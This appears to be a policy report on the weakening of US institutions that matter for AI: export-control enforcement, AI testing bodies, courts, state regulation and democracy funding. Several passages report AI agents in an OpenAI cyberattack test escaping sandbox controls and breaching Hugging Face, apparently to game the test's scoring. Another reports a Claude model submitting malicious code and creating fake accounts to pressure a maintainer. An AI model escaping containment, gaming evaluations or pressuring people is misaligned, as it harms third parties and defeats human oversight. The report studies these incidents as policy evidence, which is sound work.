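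The administration's own statements suggest that the present staff is too small. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports that each enforcement agent has an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than at comparable agencies. Peters (2026), the bureau's head of enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that violators exploit the bureau's limited staff and that the maximum penalties are too low to deter them. In July, Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) requested $301 million for enforcement and an increase from 299 positions to 669. It also requested 38 more positions in the licensing unit, including engineers who can judge what a piece of technology does.

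The administration has both withheld money from the bureau and asked Congress to give it more. In spring 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, or 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget, and senators from both parties objected to how the office was handling such funds, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Within months the administration asked Congress for $303 million for 2026. Congress gave $235 million, and Torres (2026) reports that the administration then requested $450 million for 2027. These requests make it unlikely that the administration wanted to cripple chip controls.

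More investigators are of limited use if the rules they enforce have gaps. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS's annual report says the rule would have "suffocated the global AI industry". Another rule depended on this worldwide requirement. After the Chinese company Huawei used a shell company to order what may have been millions of chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, BIS told chip factories to presume that advanced chips needed a licence unless the factory had checked the customer. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn Over Information* (2026), Warren argues that without the worldwide requirement, factories could again supply unvetted middlemen in third countries. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm,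 notes that companies with headquarters in countries such as China were still subject to licence requirements, so the alleged gap concerns middlemen.

BIS released a 132-page rule on 16 November 2026, eighteen months after dropping the Diffusion Rule. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule restricts chip sales to overseas data centres, requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and makes foreign chip factories check who owns their customers. It came amid reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed may have reached China.

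The bureau can evidently still write a complicated rule. But changing the rule doesn't bring back chips that left during those eighteen months, and Barnett classed losing track of existing chips as a danger that is difficult to reverse. It is unclear how much of the delay came from lost staff. A fully staffed bureau would also have stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule if its leaders had told it to, though it might have had a replacement ready sooner.

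Some weaknesses are procedural and would remain even if every post were filled. GAO reported that the other departments that review licence applications couldn't easily see all the relevant information, and that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them.

### Can private and foreign evaluators do the work?

One argument for discounting the centre's troubles is that others also test AI models, often with more money or better access. METR, a private evaluator, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The UK AI Security Institute, the centre's British counterpart, has about $80 million a year if the Associated Press's comparison is right. The institute was also more candid about its work in October than the American centre was at the time. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published that month, describes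 one of its own tests, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

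METR saw examples that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR could share this conclusion but not the examples behind it. Anthropic also redacted evidence behind METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

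Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sound, but nobody outside can check it. METR is a private organisation with no power to demand documents, so it sees only what a company agrees to show it. If it published redacted material, it would probably lose access to that company and perhaps to others. A developer with more to hide could decline a review. The British institute is part of a government, but it also depends on cooperation from developers that are mostly American.

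However, the American centre can't compel disclosure either, and the House bill wouldn't change that. This supports the substitution argument, because a voluntary government tester isn't obviously better than a voluntary private one. The centre does add a place to test models against classified information, a direct route to officials who can act, and trained staff to whom Congress could give legal powers after an accident. Building such a body from nothing could take years.

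Several testers are also safer than one. As an invented example, suppose METR would notice a particular dangerous ability 70 percent of the time and the centre 50 percent. If their results are independent, both would miss it 15 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for METR alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a company that withholds crucial evidence from one tester may withhold it from the other.

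The argument fails for chips because no private body can refuse an export licence or seize a shipment, as BIS did 232 times in fiscal 2025. Companies can vet their own customers, and *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 30 November 2026) reports new efforts by the leading chipmaker. But Nvidia earns money from each sale, so a regulator needs to back up its checks. Congress also has a right to information on export controls that it lacks on AI testing. A 2018 law lets the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee demand information that BIS has obtained through export controls, and Warren invoked it in July.

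### Two agencies in one department

The centre and BIS answer to the same Commerce Secretary, so their troubles may have a common cause, which would make them weaker evidence than two independent cases. Both also drew attention because something seemed to be going wrong. Journalists rarely investigate an agency that keeps its staff and does its job, so such agencies are missing from the evidence. No one can observe how the two would have fared under a different administration from 2025, so it is hard to tell which problems the change of government caused. Most of the increase in licensing delays, for example, came before the change that critics blame for it.

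Still, these cases are enough to show that agencies that matter for AI can lose much of their senior staff within about a year, even under an administration that is asking for more money for them. They also show that private evaluators can't replace every agency, since none of them can do what BIS does.

These cases can't show how much weakening the agencies changes the chance of a good transition to transformative AI. That would require finding a dangerous model that a healthier centre would have caught, or chips that reached a military laboratory because nobody was left to question the application. Megaspeed is the nearest candidate, but it isn't known how many of its chips reached China or whether more licensing officers would have stopped them. The centre's own contribution would be easier to measure. If it released its unpublished evaluations, researchers could compare them with what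 METR and the British institute found in the same models and see how often the centre caught something the others missed.

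## Case reports: courts and state governments as checks on AI decisions

A court can order an AI developer to hand over internal records, change its practices or pay for harm, and can order a cabinet secretary to withdraw an unlawful decision. The federal centre that tests AI models can't make a company tell it anything, and the White House doesn't have to act on its findings.

Courts also make legal promises credible. Suppose a government promises not to punish AI companies that report accidents. Reporting is worth 10 to a company if the government keeps its word and costs the company 30 if the government retaliates. If courts would probably stop the retaliation, the company might put the chance of fair treatment at 90 percent, and reporting is worth 6 on average. If officials often ignore courts, the chance might be 60 percent. Reporting then loses 6 on average, and the company keeps quiet.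 (These numbers are invented.)

All of this depends on people obeying judges. The US Marshals Service enforces federal court orders, but the executive branch appoints its director. Truthout's *Trump White House Refuses to Abide by 1 in 3 Court Orders* points out that the marshals might therefore ignore a judge too if the president told them to.

### How often officials have disobeyed judges

Several groups have counted how often the Trump administration has disobeyed court orders since January 2025. The Washington Post made an early count in July 2025, covering 337 lawsuits. According to Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*, the Post included cases in which plaintiffs merely claimed that the government had defied or frustrated a ruling. Thanawala's *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Associated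 Press, 2026) counts only lawsuits in which a district judge had ruled that the administration was violating an order. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025, since updated) also includes cases in which judges voiced concern about compliance.

Immigration detention has produced far more violations than any other subject. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) counts habeas cases, in which a detained person asks a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. A judge in New Jersey made the Justice Department check its record, and Courthouse News reported what the department admitted.

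| Count | Cases covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, July 2025 | 165 lawsuits with rulings against the administration | Alleged defiance in 57 (35%) |
| Thanawala, May 2026 | Lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration | Violations in 31 (about 1 in 8) |
| Just Security, March 2026 | Lawsuits other than immigration habeas cases | Concerns about compliance in 34 |
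| Pompilio, December 2026 | Immigration habeas cases | Violations in 1,444 |
| Justice Department | 547 habeas petitions in New Jersey over about three months | More than 50 violations |

Pompilio explains in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that researchers reached the figure of 1,444 by using an AI model to write programs that searched court records across the country. A person then checked that a judge had found a violation in each case. The count includes some violations that may seem trivial, such as a missed filing, as well as failures to release people on time. It was 300 in April, but part of the increase comes from finding older cases. The New Jersey figures are better for judging how often violations occur, because they include the cases in which officials obeyed. They imply about one violation for every ten petitions.

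Thanawala's count is the most informative for disputes over policy. The 31 lawsuits concerned matters such as mass layoffs, deportations and spending cuts. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of them. In 15, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both. Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at a conservative advocacy group, told Thanawala that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". Excluding those 15 would leave violations in about one blocked case in sixteen. But an order binds the government until a higher court lifts it, so winning later doesn't excuse having disobeyed it.

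Legal scholars and former judges told Thanawala that they could recall at most a few violations over the full terms of other recent presidents. They were relying on memory, and nobody seems to have searched earlier records as thoroughly. Still, 31 in fifteen months is far more than a few in four years.

Federal courts are therefore weaker than they were, but their orders still restrain the US government in most cases. In about seven of every eight lawsuits where a court blocked the administration, no judge had found that it violated the court's order. But assuming that the government will obey an order about AI now carries a risk that hardly existed a few years ago.

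### Who controls the regulators

The Supreme Court has also reduced regulators' independence. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6 to 3 that the dismissal was lawful, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception. In a separate decision the same day, the court refused to let Trump fire a Federal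 Reserve governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

A president can now dismiss a commissioner for voting to sue an AI company the president favours. If Congress created a commission to license powerful AI models, the president could probably dismiss its members too. Supporters of the ruling can reply that voters elect the president and not the regulators, as defenders of easier removal for career staff also argue.

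In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI is now more likely to lose in court, so control over AI depends more on Congress passing clear new laws.

Some judges have also stopped taking the government's word about facts. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly and given their real reasons. Just Security lists 90 cases since January 2025 in which courts distrusted what the government told them. This distrust could matter a great deal in AI cases, where officials may ask a judge to act on secret evidence about what a model can do. A sceptical judge is more likely to catch a false claim, but might also hesitate when the danger is real.

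The Supreme Court has been friendlier to the administration. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* found that the justices sided with the government in 21 of 27 interim decisions up to January 2026. But the government's lawyers choose which lower-court defeats to bring to the Court, and they presumably choose cases they expect to win.

### California against OpenAI

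In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents in the test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face thinks the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, the private evaluator, concluded in August that they seemed to be trying more to learn how OpenAI would score it.

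OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Bonta relies on two old legal ideas that were not designed for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. He also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights a community shares. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices he objects to, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly.

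Bonta is also asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it found that the company had misled a million Californians and counted each as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. How a judge counts violations could therefore matter more than whether OpenAI loses. An order to change how the company tests its models might matter more than either sum.

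OpenAI says Bonta has singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. It also says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The investigation may already have produced useful information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that the company, when Bonta's office questioned it, admitted losing control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. A state without the lawyers or legal powers to investigate would probably not have learned of the rest. The public would still have known about the break-in, because OpenAI announced it and METR investigated it.

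Weak compliance is also less of a threat here than in the federal cases. OpenAI has offices, bank accounts and customers in California, so a state court can punish it for disobedience more easily than any court can punish a president.

The slow pace of litigation is the bigger problem. The lawsuit came nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement, which was fast for a case of this kind. OpenAI introduced its GPT-6.2 models in the same month as the suit and may well replace them before any trial. Public-nuisance cases can be extremely slow. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers over lead in 2000, and the case settled in 2019.

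### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts allowed national security agencies to use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The department then used two laws against it. Section 3252 defines such risks narrowly. A 2018 law on procurement security is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it. On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

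Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the department's reasons. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

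Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She reasoned that if the department had been worried about military operations, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252.

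The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive. It wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse tasks it considered necessary. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

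Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered sabotage and deception, but not a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract. Under the majority's reading, she warned, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two rulings don't contradict each other, because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the practical result favours the Pentagon. It can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing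 on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

It is hard to say whether the government obeyed Lin's first order. Michael called it "a disgrace", and The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban stood regardless. This may not have been defiance, because Lin (2026) had put the order on hold for seven days, and it neither required the department to use Anthropic's products nor stopped it from switching suppliers. The order also couldn't lift the designation under the 2018 law.

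If courts had been too weak or frightened to rule against the president, both designations would have stood, along with his instruction to the rest of the government. Other developers would have learned that they could lose every federal customer by refusing a military demand. Davidson and colleagues describe the danger of a leader acquiring AI systems that obey any order. Developers are among the few people who can refuse to build such systems, and they are more likely to refuse if a judge will protect them from punishment.

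However, even the strongest court would have left the Pentagon free to buy a model without Anthropic's restrictions from another company, since Lin accepted that it can choose its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's decision is also not evidence of erosion, because judges who rule for the government may simply find its reading of the law more convincing. Many people would reasonably prefer that elected officials, rather than a company, decide what the military may do.

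The dispute lasted through several generations of Anthropic's models. The dates in the last column come from Anthropic's own announcements.

| 2026 | In court | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic sues; Lin blocks the measures provisionally | |
| April | | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations |
| June | | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| August | Lin's final judgment | |
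| September | D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | |
| November | Request still pending | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Lin issued her first order quickly, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and her final judgment six months after the dispute began. The D.C. Circuit did not rule before the most important date, 2 September, when the 180 days for removing Claude ran out. Its decision came about three weeks later. The delay also weakened Anthropic's complaint that the department hadn't given it advance notice. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since had a chance to respond and had failed.

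### Washington against the states

A president can't dismiss a state attorney general, so after the ruling on the FTC, states may be the most independent regulators that AI companies face. They have also written most of the country's AI rules. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026.

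The Trump administration wants to preempt, or override, many of these state rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI. A federal proposal in July specifically mentioned a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that could lead to decisions disfavouring some people. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the law.

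The states' supporters argue that the president lacks the power to override state AI laws alone. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor federal agencies have this power. EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Congress does have the power, because a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it.

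Congress has discussed at least two ways of preempting state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) describes negotiations in June over a deal that would limit some of these laws in return for support on protecting children online. On the day of that report, a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI, using the kind of power they might lose. Also in June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

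If Congress passed such a bill, it wouldn't be institutional erosion, because elected legislators would be choosing one national rule over many state ones. A strong federal rule on catastrophic risk could also be better for AI safety than many weak state rules. It would be more worrying if a president blocked state laws without Congress and left nothing in their place, especially now that he can dismiss the federal regulators who might have filled the gap.

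Trump's warning alone might have deterred weaker states. A poor state might drop a law to avoid an expensive lawsuit, and the public would lose the information it would have revealed. The case against OpenAI would have been less vulnerable, because Bonta used a general business law that predates modern AI. But under the draft House bill, OpenAI could argue that using that law to control how it trains and tests models amounts to regulating their development.

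Delay has helped the states here. Nearly a year after the December order, the administration was still trying to override their laws, and some of those laws were already in force. Delay favors an institution that is defending an existing rule, because the rule still applies in the meantime.

### The case against relying on courts

A sceptic could accept everything above and still doubt that courts matter much for transformative AI. Most lawsuits begin after something has gone wrong. A judge can make OpenAI pay for a break-in, but can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied. The final rulings described here took between six months (Lin's judgment) and fifteen months (the FTC case), while AI companies now release major new models every few months. So the worry that AI will move too fast for any government applies to healthy courts too.

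This argument is strong for sudden catastrophes but weaker for slower dangers that a judge could interrupt with an emergency order, such as a president gradually installing obedient AI systems across the government. The possibility of a lawsuit can also change what companies do beforehand. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards months before Bonta sued, although nobody outside the company knows how much fear of the law influenced that decision.

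Courts can also obstruct useful action. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 antitrust lawsuit accused the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow down AI development, which could have harmed their paying subscribers. Many people in AI safety would welcome such an agreement if it gave researchers time to make the models safer. But a fair judge applying ordinary competition law might forbid it, and a healthier court would be better able to make the companies obey.

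A well-functioning court enforces the law as it stands, so its effect on AI depends partly on what legislators have written. If legislators want companies to be free to slow down together, they can pass an exemption from competition law. If they don't, strong courts may make the transition to transformative AI slightly more dangerous by blocking such agreements. This is a reason to think that eroding the courts could help or harm, but it concerns only one kind of case, while courts' power to restrain officials and demand evidence applies to many.

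Legislators can also deal with the problem of speed by letting officials act first and judges review the decision afterwards. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an order could take effect in hours, but a president could also use it against a company that had criticised him, as Lin found the government had done with the supply chain label. As AI requires faster and stronger emergency powers, a country has more need of judges who can reverse their misuse and officials who obey those judges.

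## Experiments and the debate over priorities: can erosion be slowed at reasonable cost

Donors may agree that the world needs independent judges and competent AI testers without knowing how to help keep them. They should spend their money elsewhere if nobody can slow institutional erosion at a price they can afford, however much institutions matter. The most useful evidence comes from experiments on voters, who can remove leaders who break democratic rules, and from studies of what US funding for democracy abroad has achieved.

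### Do voters punish undemocratic candidates?

Hardly any Americans say they oppose democracy. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) tested what they would give up for it. In August and September 2018, the study showed 1,691 voters 16 pairs each of imaginary candidates for a state legislature, randomly varying the candidates' party, policies, age and profession. In many pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor of his own party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

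| Contest | Vote share an undemocratic candidate loses |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 11.7 points |
| Voters who see little policy difference between the candidates | 12.9 points |
| Voters who strongly prefer one candidate's policies | 3.0 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Combinations of party and policy typical of real elections | 3.5 points |

Only about 13 percent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position if that meant voting for the other party. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient towards their own side. Most respondents had correctly rated the same practices as undemocratic a few weeks earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain this. They also punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for attacks on democracy.

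Graham and Svolik use a simple model to explain why polarisation matters. With a single policy issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is −α(x − c)² − δM, where x is the policy the voter wants, c is the policy the candidate offers, and α is how much the voter cares about policy. M is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 if not, and δ is the weight the voter gives to democracy. Some voters will back the more democratic candidate whichever side that candidate is on. They form a band in the middle of the policy scale with width δ/(αg), where g is the gap between the candidates' policies. If δ is 2, α is 8 and g is 0.4, the band is 0.63 wide. Doubling the gap halves the band, so as parties move apart, fewer people will vote for the other side to protect democracy, even if everyone values democracy as much as before.

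A loss of 3.5 points would still defeat a candidate who was heading for 52 percent of the vote, but not one heading for 60, so voters are a much weaker check in safe seats.

These were imaginary elections, and people may act on principle more readily in surveys than in polling booths. Incerti pooled experiments on corruption and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 points in surveys but none in field experiments, where researchers gave real voters information about real politicians. Part of that gap may exist because the information in the field experiments was weak or never reached voters. But survey choices also have no consequences, and respondents like to look principled.

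Graham and Svolik have one test with real votes. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special U.S. House election, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people in the same precincts who voted the next day. Only politically moderate precincts turned against the candidate. This is a single election, and some voters may have objected to the violence rather than to what it implied about press freedom.

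Other research on voters fits this pattern. *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* (Scoggins 2022) combined earlier experiments and found that people reliably punish undemocratic behaviour on average, but that an important subset of contests departs from this average. A review article, *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?*, concludes that most voters put party loyalty first. Voters eventually removed the governments that had weakened courts in Poland and Hungary, but only after eight years in Poland and sixteen in Hungary.

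### Twenty-five attempts to change attitudes

If voters are too forgiving, perhaps they can be persuaded to be less so. The largest test is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. The researchers invited anyone to submit ideas, received 252, and chose 25 short treatments with the help of an expert panel. Most were videos, articles or quizzes. The researchers tested the treatments online on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans and questioned 8,644 of them again about two weeks later.

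| Attitude, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction | Effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to the other party | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points | 53% |

The most successful treatment against undemocratic practices asked people how many of their opponents supported such practices, then showed them that the true number was much lower. If its 5.8-point effect faded at the average rate, it would shrink to about 0.4 points within two weeks. Voelkel and colleagues followed up ten effects on undemocratic practices and violence, and only one was still detectable.

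Four treatments increased support for undemocratic practices, including one that told people their own party would dominate politics for the foreseeable future. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed cut support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. A funder who showed that video to millions of people without testing it first could have made the country more dangerous.

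Many organisations try to protect democracy by making Democrats and Republicans dislike each other less. The experiment provides little support for this approach. Academics and practitioners had predicted that treatments which reduced hostility would also tend to reduce support for undemocratic practices, with a correlation of about 0.5, but the actual correlation was 0.25.

Voelkel and colleagues wanted to learn which messages work at all, so that others could repeat and improve them, rather than find a video that would change someone permanently after one viewing. A campaign could also use a message with a short-lived effect in the last days before an election. But the study measured attitudes almost entirely. The one exception, a small task in which people divided 50 cents with a supporter of the other party, measured hostility, not willingness to defend a court. This matters because,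 according to *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (2025), citizens protect democracy only if they disapprove of a politician's conduct and also withdraw their votes.

### What money has bought abroad

Studies of democracy aid come closer to measuring conduct because they look at how countries are governed. In 2005, Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt research finds US assistance for democracy building works* reported that the effects of American aid continued for two or three years, but that human rights aid was associated with more reported violations. Some of the same researchers later updated the work for USAID, the American aid agency, in *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2018), which covered 145 countries.

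By one estimate, $10 million of democracy aid raised a country's score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index by about 7 points out of 100 between 1992 and 2000, but by only about a third of a point between 2001 and 2014. Part of this drop may come from a change in the spending data, and the 1990s were also an unusually easy time to promote democracy.

The effect was weaker in countries that were already backsliding, where a donor worried about erosion would most want it to work. It was stronger when funding was steady and concentrated on one or two kinds of programme. Programmes for good governance had the most consistent benefits, and they also seemed to help political competition, civil society and the media. Programmes aimed directly at political competition did worse.

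Aid agencies choose which countries to help, so the evidence isn't experimental. USAID might favour countries that are about to improve anyway. Finkel and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found a positive effect, but such corrections are never certain to work.

Their estimate does not apply to the United States, where $10 million buys much less than in a poor country with a small civil service. The American score on the same index fell by about 10 points in 2025. At a third of a point per $10 million, reversing the whole fall would take only $300 million, which is implausible because American presidential campaigns spend several times as much every four years. The results for good governance are more useful, because they suggest that patient support for particular public bodies can work at least as well as support for parties and elections.

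### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually compare causes with a three-part test. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve, and neglectedness is how few resources it already has. Written as a formula, the good done by an extra dollar is

(good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar).

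The last term, neglectedness, can differ hugely between causes. A million dollars is a tenth of the annual budget of the American centre that tests AI models. It is 0.05 percent of the $2 billion or more that the US government was spending each year on democracy abroad, according to the 2020 essay *Democracy Promotion as an EA Cause Area*. For the million to do as much good in the larger field, the other two terms would together have to be 200 times as large. Democracy work abroad has become much more neglected since then, because the Trump administration closed USAID.

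In early 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the test to American democracy and rated its importance high, its tractability unclear and its neglectedness moderately high. The writer soon added that nationwide protests might mean it was less neglected. Sceptics replied that lawsuits were the main defence and that plenty of lawyers were already bringing them. They also doubted that campaign tactics change national elections much, or that clever newcomers would have anything to add. One commenter didn't expect the president to defy court orders openly, but judges have since found violations, which make that prediction look less accurate.

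The more hopeful respondents compared democracy with global health, a crowded field that effective altruists had improved by working out which charities did the most good. They suggested evaluating democracy groups in the same way and giving more attention to underlying causes, such as partisan primaries, which receive little money during a crisis.

*Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn't EAs Help Animals?* raised the argument again in 2026. Its author, Alene, wrote that she kept coming across large protests for democracy within a few blocks of her home, while hardly anybody was helping farmed animals. One commenter replied that no other cause can succeed if the great powers all become repressive autocracies. Another, Tobias Häberli, answered that good work also depends on food, water and the internet, and that being a precondition doesn't make something a priority.

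Häberli is right that donors should consider what their next dollar changes, and the world will go on growing food without help from effective altruists. But the comparison with food fits elections much better than it fits AI oversight. Millions of Americans vote, protest and give money to defend elections, whereas few people know that the government's AI testing centre has no basis in law.

A third commenter under Alene's post pointed out that a cause can be crowded while research on how to help it is scarce. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, has directed $56 million, and the commenter believes most of it came from people outside effective altruism. If a similar group for democracy spent $1 million and moved $50 million from existing programmes to ones twice as effective, it would do as much good as a donor who gave the existing programmes another $50 million. But it is hard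 to know which programmes are twice as effective, and experiments so far have mostly identified messages whose effects fade.

Democracy also has several distinct features. An older framework on the same forum lists seven, including competitive elections, civil liberties, participation and well-informed voters, and considers how each might affect the long-term future. Competitive elections make it easier to remove a would-be dictator. Civil liberties help people challenge mistakes, but they may also let dangerous technical knowledge spread. Making governments more responsive to voters reduces the risk of war only if voters want war less than their leaders do. The framework was a short, tentative project, but it shows why a funder should identify which feature a grant would strengthen before asking whether it helps "democracy".

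### Brennan's case for political donations

Brennan (2025), in *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates*, made the most practical proposal. Brennan argues that the Trump administration is weakening American democracy and that, if AGI comes by about 2030, the same administration will write the rules for it. An administration that replaces experts with loyalists therefore endangers both democracy and the regulation of AGI.

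Brennan linked the two causes but mostly made separate recommendations for each. For donors who care about AI safety, Brennan suggested Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two state legislators with records on AI regulation who were running for Congress. Other donors got a list of candidates who might win Republican seats or help Democrats in future disputes over electoral districts.

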